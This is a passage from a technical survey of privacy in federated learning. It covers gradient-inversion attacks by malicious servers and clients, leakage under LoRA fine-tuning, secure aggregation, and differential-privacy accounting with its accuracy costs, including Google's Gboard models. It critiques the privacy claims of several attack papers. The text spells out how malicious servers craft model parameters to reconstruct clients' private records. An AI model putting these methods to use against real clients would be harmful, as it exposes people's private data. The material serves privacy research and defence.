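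Earlier attacks of this kind couldn't distinguish one remaining record from several, so some of the records they reconstructed were blends of real ones. Nobody can spot a blended row of ages and incomes by eye. Diana and colleagues solve this by randomly changing the later layers between rounds, which changes the error terms. If only one record is left, the weight part can change only in scale, for example from (0.1, 0.45) to (0.04, 0.18). With the two records from the earlier example, new error terms of 0.2 and 0.6 would also change its direction, from (0.17, 0.24) to (0.26, 0.12). The server can therefore verify its reconstructions without seeing the original data.

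In the main test, the client held 2,048 records from ACS Income, a dataset based on US census surveys, and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 records within 11 rounds and verified them by round 12, with no false records. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even with its best setting. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 real records, along with about 430 blends of records that the attacker couldn't distinguish from real ones.

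This result shows that a large batch alone does not protect the data. The attack requires the client to train on the same full dataset in each round, take one step at a time and use a network whose first layer is linear. The server must also know the range of each column, but it needs no similar data and adds no layers.

Researchers disagree about how practical such attacks are. Du and colleagues describe gradient inversion as "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", but their experiments cover honest-but-curious servers and images. They exclude malicious servers on the grounds that clients could easily notice the changes, and Guo and colleagues do the same. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 107 publications in *SoK*, also presented at USENIX Security 2025, and were less reassured. They agree that gradient matching is most effective with small batches and single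 steps, but warn that newer attacks alter models in ways that are hard to detect and that clients lack defences against these. They add that standard image scores often underestimate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction. At the same conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an attack designed for realistic settings in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*.

*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that clients check the parameters they receive for statistical anomalies before training, when nothing has leaked yet. It argues that such checks make malicious servers a manageable threat. The attack of Diana and colleagues seems easy to catch this way, since 1,000 neurons with identical weights would be very unusual in a real model. Diana and colleagues assume that clients don't inspect the parameters, so whether a federated system is safe from their attack may depend on whether its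 client software does.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Clients that adapt a large pretrained model often train only a small addition to it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a layer's original weight matrix W stays fixed and the client trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, W contains 147,456 values, while A and B at rank 8 contain 6,144 in total. The client uploads only A and B.

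Sending fewer numbers makes reconstruction harder, but the exact leak can survive. For one input x with error terms e, the gradients are

A: (Bᵀe)xᵀ, B: e(Ax)ᵀ.

Training usually starts with B at zero. The gradient of A is then zero too, and the gradient of B reveals only Ax, which is eight numbers instead of 384. Once B is no longer zero, the rows of A's gradient are multiples of x, and the server can recover the layer's input except for its scale. Transformers send many words or image patches through each layer at once, and their contributions to the gradient add up. A rank-8 gradient can't separate more than eight of them. This is consistent with *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), which says that DAGER, an attack on text, requires the text to have no more tokens than the rank.

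Guo and colleagues tested gradient matching on images with this and similar kinds of efficient fine-tuning. They reconstructed small images fairly well but failed on large ones from ImageNet. Badiya and colleagues found that attacks on LoRA often recovered image patches in the wrong order, because the uploaded gradients contained too little information about position. In their attack, the server therefore specifies a model with extra trainable position values in each block, and clients upload the gradients of these values too.

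The experiments used a small vision transformer, mostly with one image and one training step, and the server had a generator trained on similar images. The extra values improved PSNR by 10.14 dB on CIFAR-10, 7.83 dB on faces at 128×128 pixels and 11.74 dB on cars at 64×64. A 10 dB gain reduces the squared error to about a tenth.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the design and then follows the protocol. But the server chose the part of the design that leaks the most, the position values in every block, and standard vision transformers don't have these in every block. The results show that LoRA alone doesn't prevent reconstruction, but they are weaker evidence about a client that fine-tunes a standard model.

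### What secure aggregation hides

Most of these attacks need an individual client's upload, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, and one client adds it to its upload while the other subtracts it.

Suppose clients P, Q and R want to send 4, 7 and 1. P and Q share the number 50, Q and R share 20, and P and R share 13. P sends 4 + 50 + 13 = 67, Q sends 7 − 50 + 20 = −23, and R sends 1 − 20 − 13 = −32. The uploads add up to 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1, but no single upload reveals the value behind it. In practice, the clients use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so each upload looks completely random.

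Secure aggregation blocks the direct use of Xia and colleagues' attack and the label formula on a single client. However, it requires more communication and computation, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a server without access to individual gradients can't check them for sabotage.

The server still sees the sum. If each client takes a single training step, this sum is the gradient of one large batch of all the clients' data. If 100 clients each use 16 images, an honest-but-curious server has to separate 1,600 images, far more than gradient matching has been shown to separate. It can still apply the label formula to the sum and learn the label proportions for the whole group. This may be harmless for a large group of hospitals, but when only two take part, the sum gives each one little privacy.

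A malicious server has more options. The attack of Diana and colleagues was designed to extract single records from a large batch, but its arithmetic doesn't require those records to come from one client. If the same clients take part in every round with the same data, the attack should in principle work on the sum of their gradients, although the server wouldn't learn whose record it had found. A server could also send every client except the target parameters that leave the first layer inactive. Their gradients for that layer would then be zero, and the sum would contain only the target's. Clients could detect this by comparing the models they receive. The target can't rely on that check if the server secretly controls all the other participants, and the server can then subtract their uploads from the sum to get the target's gradient exactly.

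## How differential privacy bounds each kind of leak

To get a differential privacy guarantee, a client has to know the most that one unit of data can change what it shares. The client can calculate this from the blending weights if it shares a blend of images, but usually can't if it shares a model's outputs or parameters, because there is no general way to calculate how far one record can shift a trained neural network. It then has to limit each record's influence during training. In the examples below, δ = 0.00001 and the unit of privacy is one record, except where it is stated to be the client.

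### Adding noise to blended images

Seo and colleagues give a formula for mixup with noise. Each client picks two of its n images at random, averages them with equal weights, and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and every label value. If it uploads m of these blends, the formula simplifies to

ε = R + 2√(R · ln(1/δ)), where R = (m/4n) · (d_x/σ_x² + d_y/σ_y²).

Here d_x is the number of pixels, d_y is the number of classes, and σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the noise added to the pixel values and the labels. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and ten classes. With 500 images, pixel values between 0 and 1, and noise of standard deviation 1 on every value, ten blends give R = 3.97 and ε ≈ 17.5, and a hundred blends give ε ≈ 82. Under this formula, reaching ε = 1 with ten blends requires a standard deviation of about 13.8, nearly fourteen times the difference between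 black and white.

The formula is wrong when there is little noise. Seo and colleagues take it from a 2019 theorem by Kangwook Lee and colleagues, whose analysis uses Rényi differential privacy. In this system, each release has a cost for every number α above 1, and the costs at the same α add up. A total cost of c(α) converts to

ε = c(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the analyst may choose the α that gives the lowest result. Saha, Tonoy and Imtiaz (2024), in *DP-CDA*, restate Lee and colleagues' cost for one blend. For two images, it is (α/8)(d_x/σ_x² + d_y/σ_y²). Any given image has only a 2/n chance of being in a particular blend. If we multiply the cost by 2/n and by the number of blends, then choose the best α, we get exactly the formula of Seo and colleagues.

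That multiplication underestimates ε because it counts a rare, large leak as a small one. Suppose a client holds 499 black images and one white one. The white image has about a 4% chance of being in at least one of ten blends, and it raises the average brightness of any blend that includes it by 0.5. Averaging over 784 pixels shrinks the noise from 1 to 1/28, so the rise is 14 standard deviations, which noise alone would practically never produce. A δ of 0.00001 is too small to cover an event with a 4% probability, so the true ε is above 95, not 17.5.

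*AirMixML* (Koda, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer formula that accounts more carefully for the random choice of images. For the same ten blends, it gives an upper limit of about 1,900, far above 95. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) notes that Lee and colleagues' bounds tend to be loose when privacy is weak, but even ε = 95 offers no useful protection. With noise of 13.8, the simple formula overestimates ε. Standard Rényi accounting for randomly sampled Gaussian releases puts ε below 0.9, so this much noise is enough for ε = 1.

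These figures don't apply to Oh and colleagues' accuracy experiments, which used unequal weights (λ = 0.1) and no noise. Koda and colleagues extend the analysis to unequal weights by using the largest weight in the blend. At λ = 0.1, one image has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the client needs 1.8 times as much noise for the same privacy loss per blend. Without noise, no value of ε is large enough, because in the black-and-white example any trace of brightness proves that the white image was in the data. A noiseless scheme could satisfy the definition only with a δ of at least 4% for ten blends and 33% for a hundred.

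### Clipping images and blending more of them

The number of pixels appears in the formula because the worst case is an all-white image among all-black ones. Saha and colleagues remove this dependence by clipping. They measure each image's norm, its straight-line distance from an image of zeros, and scale down the pixel values of any image whose norm exceeds a limit c. The noise then depends on c and on how many images go into each blend. A white image of 784 pixels has a norm of 28, while a digit drawn with 100 white pixels on black has a norm of 10. A limit of 10 would leave that digit unchanged and roughly halve the noise needed for equal blends of two. Clipping doesn't help if it scales down most images, because they then become fainter as the noise decreases.

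Saha and colleagues' proof has two gaps. First, it assumes that each blend draws on the whole dataset, but the algorithm blends images from a single class. With ten equal classes, an image is ten times as likely to be in a blend of its own class as the proof assumes, although only a tenth of the blends are of that class. The privacy loss grows roughly with the square of this probability, so the total is about ten times the proof's figure. Second, the algorithm rescales each pixel using the mean and spread of the private dataset, so one image can slightly change all the others. The proof doesn't account for this effect. The client could fix the second gap by taking the mean and spread from public data.

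Blending more images reduces the influence of each. Borgnia and colleagues designed their method to repair InstaHide by replacing its random sign flips with Laplace noise. They show that averaging k images before adding noise makes ε at least k times smaller than it would be if the same noise were added to unblended images. The drawback is that each image is also more likely to be in any given blend.

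*NeuroMixGDP* (Li, Cao and Yao, 2022) describes a typical setting in which a data holder releases 50,000 blends from 50,000 records at ε = 2. By the paper's formula, each blend averages about 64 records, so each record contributes to about 64 blends. The noise is about 0.84 times the largest change one record can make to a blend. The method blends features, which are the numbers that a late layer of a publicly trained network computes from each image, but the privacy calculation is the same as for clipped pixels.

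These guarantees protect individual images. If the guarantee must cover a client's whole dataset, choosing images at random no longer helps, because a different dataset could change every blend completely. The client would then need noise of about 330 to release ten blends of digits at ε = 1.

### Why averaging outputs doesn't bound a record's influence

In federated distillation with a public dataset, a client's output for each example is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The largest possible change is from full confidence in one class to full confidence in another, a distance of √2. If one record could reverse the model's prediction on all 5,000 public examples in each of ten rounds, the total change would be

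√(5,000 × 10 × 2) ≈ 316.

For ε = 1, the exact condition of Balle and Wang requires noise of about 1,180 on each probability, and the textbook formula gives about 1,530. Either amount would completely hide the probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

One record probably has far less influence on a real network than the worst-case limit allows, but a guarantee needs a proven limit. Some simple models, such as linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, have much smaller provable limits. For an ordinary neural network, the client can use only the worst-case limit.

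Sending less data hardly changes the calculation. *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* (Sattler, Marban and colleagues, 2020) cuts the communication in federated distillation by a factor of more than 100, partly by rounding the probabilities. The coarsest rounding, to one bit per class, leaves only the most likely class in each output. One record might still change that class, and moving a 1 from one class to another is also a distance of √2. Using 500 public examples instead of 5,000 lowers the total change from 316 to 100, which still requires noise of about 370.

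If the model stays the same, one image among 200 has only a small effect on the average output for its label. But the image also helped to train the model, so it could in principle change the model's output on every other image. In the experiment of Jeong and colleagues, each device had about 200 images of each digit and uploaded ten averages in each of 16 rounds. The worst-case change is √(16 × 10 × 2) ≈ 17.9, so a device would need noise of about 67 for ε = 1.

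### Training the model privately before sharing outputs

A client can avoid this problem by training its model with differential privacy. The model's outputs on public examples are then post-processing, so the client can release any number of them without further privacy loss. The privacy loss comes instead from the training steps, including those in later rounds.

Averages by label need extra noise because the client computes them on private examples. Once the model has its own privacy guarantee, the client only has to hide each image's direct effect on the average for its label. With 200 digit images per label, that effect is at most about √2/200 ≈ 0.007 in each round, or 0.028 over 16 rounds, which requires noise of only about 0.1. A hospital with a single scan of a rare disease would need 200 times as much noise on the average for that disease, about 21.

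These privacy losses add up in the hybrid design, where clients upload both seed samples and averages. If a client uses ε = 1 for its blended seed samples, ε = 1 for its averages and ε = 2 for private training, basic composition gives a total of ε = 4, with δ = 0.00003.

### Noisy votes from many models

Another approach, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), works with ordinary training:

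1. A data holder splits its records into separate groups and trains one model, or teacher, on each group.
2. Every teacher votes for the most likely class of a public example.
3. The data holder adds Gaussian noise to the vote count for each class and publishes only the winning class.
4. Anyone can use the published labels to train a new model, which counts as post-processing.

One record can completely change the teacher trained on it but affects no other teacher, so it can move at most one vote per example from one class to another, a distance of √2. For 100 public examples, the total distance is √200 ≈ 14.1, and ε = 1 requires noise of about 53 on each count. If 220 of 250 teachers vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog", the published label is "cat" about 98% of the time. If they split 130 to 120, the label is little better than a guess between the two. More elaborate accounting assigns less privacy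 loss to examples on which the teachers agree, but the resulting ε depends on the private data, so the data holder must be careful about publishing it.

In a federated version, each client's model is one teacher. The guarantee then covers everything a client holds, because removing a client removes only one vote from each count. The total change over 100 public examples is at most 10, and ε = 1 needs noise of about 37. This works well with 1,000 clients, but with ten hospitals the noise would be larger than any vote count. The noise protects clients only if nobody sees their individual votes, which requires a trusted server or secure aggregation. Private Evolution's noisy votes on candidate texts and images rely on the same limit on each participant's influence.

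### Private gradient descent

To share parameters safely, a client has to limit how much each record can change them. Adding noise only to the finished parameters runs into the same difficulty as adding noise to outputs, because one record's influence on them has no known limit. Private gradient descent, or DP-SGD, limits that influence at each training step:

1. The client includes each record in the step with a small probability q.
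2. It computes a separate gradient for every included record and scales down any gradient longer than a limit C.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each entry of the total.
4. It divides the result by the expected number of records and updates the parameters.

With a clipping limit of C = 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. The client has to clip each gradient before adding them together. If it clipped only the total, an unusual record could dominate the result, because its gradient might be hundreds of times longer than the others. If the client clips each gradient first, including or leaving out a record changes the total by at most C.

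The number z is the noise multiplier. If a record took part in a single step with z = 1, ε would be about 4.4. If it took part in 1,000 such steps, ε would be about 630. Random sampling reduces this enormously, because in most steps the record isn't there at all. For many sampled steps, Li and colleagues use a formula that treats the whole training run as a single Gaussian release whose ratio of sensitivity to noise is

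μ = q√T · √(e^(1/z²) − 1),

where T is the number of steps. With q = 1%, T = 1,000 and z = 1, μ is about 0.41, which corresponds to ε ≈ 1.6. The formula becomes exact only as the number of steps grows, and it can give too low an answer. Rényi accounting gives a proven upper limit of about 2.1 for the same training run.

This reduction depends on keeping secret which records are sampled at each step. On average, a record takes part in ten of the 1,000 steps. Against an observer who knew which ten, the record would have only the protection of ten releases without sampling, for which ε is about 18.

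The guarantee holds even if a malicious server chooses the model's parameters, as long as the client clips each record's gradient and adds the noise itself. In Diana and colleagues' attack, the server sets the parameters so that one record stands out in the gradient. Clipping limits the length of that record's gradient under any parameters, and the noise doesn't shrink when the other records' gradients cancel out.

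### Private federated averaging

Private federated averaging applies the same method to whole clients. Each client selected for a round trains as usual, subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it ended with, and clips this entire update to length C. The server, or the clients together, adds noise to the sum of the updates. A client's update can't be longer than C, however many records it has or steps it took, so the guarantee covers everything the client holds, including its label proportions.

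With 10,000 phones, each taking part in 1% of 1,000 rounds, a noise multiplier of 1 again gives ε of at most about 2.1. This bound holds against someone who sees only the noisy results and doesn't know which phones took part in each round. The server usually knows, because it selects the phones, so sampling gives them no extra protection from the server.

With only ten hospitals, the same guarantee would require a lot of noise. All ten normally take part in every round, so sampling can't reduce the amount needed. For 100 rounds at ε = 1, the noise multiplier would have to be about 37. Even after averaging over the ten hospitals, the noise on every parameter would be 3.7 times the length of the longest permitted update.

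The hospitals could instead run private gradient descent on their own records. Each hospital would choose its batches in secret and add noise before uploading, so its patients would have a privacy guarantee even against the server. But the guarantee would cover only individual records, not facts about the hospital as a whole.

### Trusted, local and joint noise

Suppose 1,000 clients each hold a number between 0 and 1, and the server computes their average with ε = 1. Each number can change the sum by at most 1, so the sum needs noise of about 3.7. The accuracy of the average depends on who adds this noise.

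| Who adds the noise | Noise on each upload | Noise in the average | Whom a client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | None | 0.0037 | The server |
| Each client separately | 3.7 | 0.12 | Nobody |
| All clients jointly, with secure aggregation | 0.12 | 0.0037 | The aggregation protocol and most of the other clients |

If each client protects its upload separately, the sum contains 1,000 independent noise terms. These partly cancel, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, to about 118. The system would need a million clients to make the average as accurate as it is with a trusted server. When clients add noise jointly, as in PrE-Text, each adds only a small share of the total.

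Joint noise depends on other clients adding their shares. If 200 of the 1,000 clients disconnect, their noise is missing from the sum and ε rises from 1 to about 1.13. If the server secretly controls half of the clients, it can subtract their noise, which raises ε to about 1.5. Clients can compensate by adding somewhat more than their share.

Separate seed samples get no benefit from joint noise, because the server uses the individual images rather than their sum. AirMixML avoids this problem by having devices transmit their images at the same time and on the same frequency, so the radio waves add up and the server receives only a blend. Interference and the receiver's electronics supply the noise. When a device transmits with less power, its image is fainter relative to that noise, and ε falls.

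In Koda and colleagues' algorithm, the server measures the radio channel and tells the devices how noisy it is. A dishonest server could exaggerate the noise, which would make the devices transmit with too much power. A server with a better receiver than expected would also get clearer images. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on the server's honesty and equipment, whereas a device that adds its own noise knows how much it added.

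### What the guarantee leaves open

A guarantee for each record does not hide a client's label proportions. Suppose a client with 500 images publishes the number of images in each class, with enough noise added for ε = 1. Adding or removing one image changes one count by 1, so noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 is enough. If 300 of the images show cats, the published count will usually be between 293 and 307. Anyone who sees the counts can then tell that about 60% of the client's images show cats, even though the guarantee for each image still holds.

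Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from copying a model, since copying is post-processing. An owner who wants to keep the model itself secret has to restrict access to its outputs.

A per-record privacy guarantee protects less when records are related. Because ε grows with the number of records in a group, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each scan allows ε = 5 for a patient with five scans. The hospital can fix this by treating all of a patient's scans as one unit or by limiting how many scans each patient contributes.

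Differential privacy compares the results with and without one person's data, so it doesn't cover what other people's data reveals about that person. If several members of a family have the same inherited disease and are all in the data, removing one person's record leaves the relatives' records, which may reveal nearly as much about that person's risk. For the same reason, the definition permits general discoveries. If a differentially private model shows that a certain job damages people's lungs, an insurer can apply this finding to someone who does that job and was never in the dataset.

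## What the noise costs in accuracy, and how attacks fare against it

In private federated averaging, the cost of the noise depends mainly on how many clients share it and how many parameters it has to cover. Suppose m clients each send an update of d numbers, clipped to length C, and the noise multiplier is 1. The sum then contains independent noise with standard deviation C on every number. Over d numbers, this noise has a total length of about C√d, so the average contains noise of length

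C√d / m.

A layer that connects the 784 pixels of a digit to 16 neurons has 12,544 weights, and √12,544 = 112. If each client adds the full noise itself, the noise is √m times as long, with a length of C√d/√m.

| Clients | Noise added once, to the sum | Full noise added by every client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2C | 35.4C |
| 100 | 1.12C | 11.2C |
| 10,000 | 0.011C | 1.12C |

The average update can't be longer than C, so with ten clients the noise is at least 11 times as long as the average update. With 10,000 clients, the noise is about 1% of C.

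Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction each round while useful updates tend to point the same way. Over T rounds, updates that point the same way add up to T times their length, while independent noise adds up to only √T times its length. But ten hospitals that all take part in every round gain nothing from this, because they have to raise the noise multiplier by a factor of √T to keep the same total ε. Phones avoid this problem because there are so many of them that each takes part in only a few rounds.

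### Measured losses with few clients

A small group of clients can add much less noise if the unit of privacy is one record. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, trained image classifiers with ten clients that clipped each example's gradient and added noise before uploading. The table gives test accuracy at δ = 0.00001.

| Noise multiplier | ε per image | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
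|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 80.9% | 73.4% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 79.6% | 65.1% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 78.3% | 63.8% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 77.8% | 59.2% |

Accuracy fell far more on the harder task. Even without noise, the digit model was poor for MNIST, where simple networks usually exceed 98% accuracy, so these losses may not carry over to well-trained models.

Medical results vary a lot. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) divided 1,600 chest X-rays, half of them from COVID-19 patients, among four clients. Accuracy was 81.7% at ε = 1 and 85.7% at ε = 16, each with a spread of about 2.3 points. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), record-level noise lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare outcomes, from 0.255 to 0.215. The private model predicted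 67% of deaths, up from 44%, but raised about six false alarms for each correct one, up from 3.5.

The mortality benchmark protected individual records rather than whole clients because only five clients took part in each round. According to the paper, this makes the ε for a whole client unusably large "regardless of the noise scale". Enough noise can achieve any ε, but the amount needed here would obscure the average of the five updates.

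Where the noise is added affects accuracy as much as the arithmetic suggests. *Private Computation Space* (2026) tested federated learning for agriculture. With ten stations in different climate zones, the model explained 88% of the variation without noise and 84% at ε = 10.49 when a secure server added the noise. In another task, noise added by each client made the shared model worse than the models sites trained alone, which removes the reason to collaborate. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) likewise found that models were more accurate when noise was added jointly rather than separately, at every ε it tried.

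Adding clients helps only if it also adds training data. When *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) split a fixed training set among more clients, every method got worse. Giving each client more examples generally improved accuracy.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, argue that private gradient descent can never quite reach the result of ordinary training. For a simple bowl-shaped error function, they bound the remaining gap by

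η · l · a²σ² / 2c,

where η is the learning rate, a the clipping limit, σ the noise scale, and l and c describe how curved the bowl is. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a gap must remain, and lowering the learning rate during training shrinks it. It also seems to lack a factor for the number of parameters, although the total variance of the noise grows with that number.

An alternative is to add noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that the shared gradient stays at a fixed angle to the true one. This preserves the direction of training, but it can't give differential privacy, because an attacker with two candidate records can compute the gradient of each and check which one lies at that angle to the shared gradient.

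### Google's keyboard models

Google's keyboard for Android phones, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest and correct words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty of them, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The unit of privacy is one device. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round, with a noise multiplier of 7, so for the smallest model the noise in one round was about

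7 × √2,400,000 / 6,500 ≈ 1.7 times C.

Google can't choose phones at random, because they take part only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network. It therefore uses DP-FTRL, which doesn't rely on random sampling. DP-FTRL adds noise to the running total of all updates so far, and arranges the noise in a tree so that the total after 2,000 rounds contains at most about ten noise terms. For the smallest model, the combined length of these terms is about 5C, while 2,000 updates that all pointed in the same direction could add up to 2,000C.

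Performance changed little in live use. People picked the new US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of the previous model, which had no differential privacy, while accuracy rose by 0.11%. In Brazilian Portuguese, both measures rose slightly. These tests don't isolate the effect of the noise, because the new models had also been pretrained on public web text.

Larger groups of phones improve privacy without reducing accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones per round at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with 6,500 phones at a multiplier of 7. The average contains about the same amount of noise in both cases, but in the larger group 13 times as much noise masks each phone's contribution. Final accuracy was similar or slightly better with more phones. Larger groups also use each phone more often, which offsets part of the privacy gain.

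*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024, Gboard's next-word models had differential privacy guarantees from ε = 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest value required more than 12,000 phones per round and a rule that no phone could take part more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

In the newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload their training data once, in encrypted form, to secure server hardware that will run only published programs. Because all the data is available, the program can space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. For one English model trained over 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most three times, compared with eight under the old system, so the same privacy guarantee needed a noise multiplier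 of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new system's model matched the existing model on typing speed and on how often people changed words. Daly and colleagues state privacy loss on another scale, on which the new model scored 0.215 and the old one 0.641, corresponding to ε ≈ 4.1 and 7.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible true-positive rate for membership inference is 0.75% against the new model, down from 2.5% against the old one.

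Outsiders can inspect the published programs, which they couldn't do for the old server. But the phones now send raw training data instead of model updates. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses, and an attacker who broke it and obtained the keys could read what people had typed.

### Pretraining and smaller updates

A model pretrained on public data needs fewer private training steps. For Gboard, pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds at the same accuracy. Google later used a large language model to write text resembling phone messages. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that pretraining on this text gave a 22.8% relative improvement in next-word accuracy over pretraining on web pages. After private training on real messages, the advantage was slight.

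Pretraining helps most when the public data resembles the private data. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) measured how often a model scores a random image with a condition above one without it (guessing would give 50%).

| Starting point | No noise | ε between 7.7 and 8.6 | ε between 0.7 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 88.8 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
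| DINOv3, a general image model | 89.5 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| MIMIC, a set of hospital X-rays | 90.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |

The starting point hardly affected accuracy without noise, but once noise was added, the model that started from X-rays lost less than half as much accuracy as the others. Most of the loss occurred by ε ≈ 8. Tightening the guarantee to ε ≈ 1 lowered accuracy by only about two more points, so accuracy was a poor reason for choosing the weaker guarantee.

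*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) found the same pattern on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays. At ε ≤ 1, a model that started from random parameters scored 52.9, one pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.2, and one pretrained on other X-rays scored 78.0. Even without noise, a model that started from random parameters scored only 64.9. However, the privacy guarantee covers only the patients in the private training set, so the people whose X-rays were used for pretraining need separate protection.

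Pretraining also allows clients to leave most parameters fixed. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters trained, so training 1% of them makes it a tenth as long. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Action Recognition via Differentially Private Selective Tuning and Efficient Communication* (2026) tested this with two clients and a video classifier at ε = 1.33 and δ = 0.0001. The classifier was more than 50 percentage points more accurate when the clients trained only selected parameters than when they trained all of them.

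*EFFEKT* (2026), in which clients also train few parameters, reports that accuracy fell noticeably only at ε = 2.5 and 1. Training ran for 500 rounds, with a tenth of the clients in each. But these ε values depend on random sampling, which doesn't protect clients from a server that knows who took part. Each client takes part in about 50 rounds, so a stated ε of 2.5 becomes roughly 7 to 9 against such a server.

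### Who bears the loss

Clipping and noise don't affect everyone equally. If a typical record has a gradient of length 1 and an unusual one has a gradient of length 10, a clipping limit of 1 leaves the first unchanged and removes nine-tenths of the second. The noise then hides patterns that only a few records share. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) tested predictions of high blood pressure and found that strong noise harmed the results more for people without the condition than for people with it, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show.

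Training on a small population can reduce privacy instead of accuracy. Xu and colleagues used the same noise for every language, with an estimated 830,000 phones available in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the next-word model had ε ≈ 13.7 for Portugal and ε ≈ 6.2 for Brazil, even though the Brazilian model trained for almost seven times as many rounds.

People whose phones were seldom idle also had less influence on the model. During 38 days of training a Japanese model on Google's older system, only 24% of the phones that were available at some point contributed. The newer system used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected by the time training began.

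### Venom

No attack can do better than a correctly computed differential privacy bound allows. If an attack reconstructs images from gradients released under a small stated ε, either the noise was too weak for that ε or much of the image came from what the attacker already knew.

Hu, Yuan and colleagues report in *Venom* (AAAI 2026) that they reconstructed images from a single noisy gradient in under a second. The attack divides the output layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients, as in the exact leak from a linear layer, and combines the results from the classes with the strongest signals. This gives a noisy version of the features the network computed from the image. A second network, which the attacker has trained on similar images, turns these features into a picture.

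The table shows the share of pictures with a structural similarity above 0.5, at δ = 0.00001 and a clipping limit of 1. Each ε covers one gradient, not a whole training run.

| ε | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% | 28% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% | 45% |

Hu and colleagues give two different rules for the noise. The steps for training the second network use the textbook formula with a sensitivity of 1, which gives a standard deviation of 4.8 at ε = 1. Elsewhere they give the sensitivity as 2C/m, where m is the size of the client's dataset. For a client with 1,000 images, that lowers the standard deviation to about 0.01, roughly 500 times smaller. Dividing by 1,000 would be wrong here, because the attack targets the gradient of one image.

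The results at ε = 1 are hard to reconcile with noise of 4.8. The attack clips the weight and bias gradients separately, so their combined length is at most √2. The exact ceiling for Gaussian noise then implies that a 90% success rate on digits would require the attack to pass the same test at least 84% of the time when given pure noise. On CIFAR-10, it would have to pass 61% of the time with pictures unrelated to the private photographs. That seems very unlikely, so the noise was probably much weaker than the stated ε requires. Running the attack on pure noise could settle the question, but Hu and colleagues don't report doing so.

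### The attack on locally private federated learning

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a malicious server adds layers to the model before sending it to the victim. These layers put each image's gradient in a separate row, remove the background, and repeat the bias gradients hundreds of times so that the server can average out the noise in them. The server recovered the main subjects of 16 ImageNet photographs from a single upload, with an average similarity of 0.836.

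The stated guarantee was ε = 10 with δ = 0.01, and the clipping limit was 10. You and colleagues set the noise by the formula

σ = 2C / (mε) = 2 × 10 / (1,000 × 10) = 0.002.

The formula assumes the upload averages 1,000 separately clipped records. In the attack, the client averages 16 records and clips only the result, so one record could change the upload by up to 20. Reaching ε = 10 would need noise of about 7.0 by the exact condition of Balle and Wang, which is 3,500 times the noise that You and colleagues used. Their noise gives an ε of about 50 million. If the client had clipped each record separately, ε would still have been about 50,000.

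The attack concentrates the image information in 16 rows of the separation layer, where a typical entry can reach about 0.006, three times the noise of 0.002 on each weight. This makes the information stand out even though the noise is larger than the gradient in total length. Over the layer's roughly 154 million weights for the image pixels, the noise has a length of about 25, more than twice that of the longest permitted gradient. The malicious model makes the leak easier to extract, but the attack succeeds only because the noise was too small to provide the claimed guarantee.

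### A malicious client with an honest server

Yue and colleagues' attacker is one of the ten clients. It gets the average update from the difference between the shared models it receives in two consecutive rounds. It applies gradient matching to this update, using a pretrained image generator to keep the reconstructed pictures realistic. It also uploads harmful updates to slow training, since models that have learned less tend to leak more.

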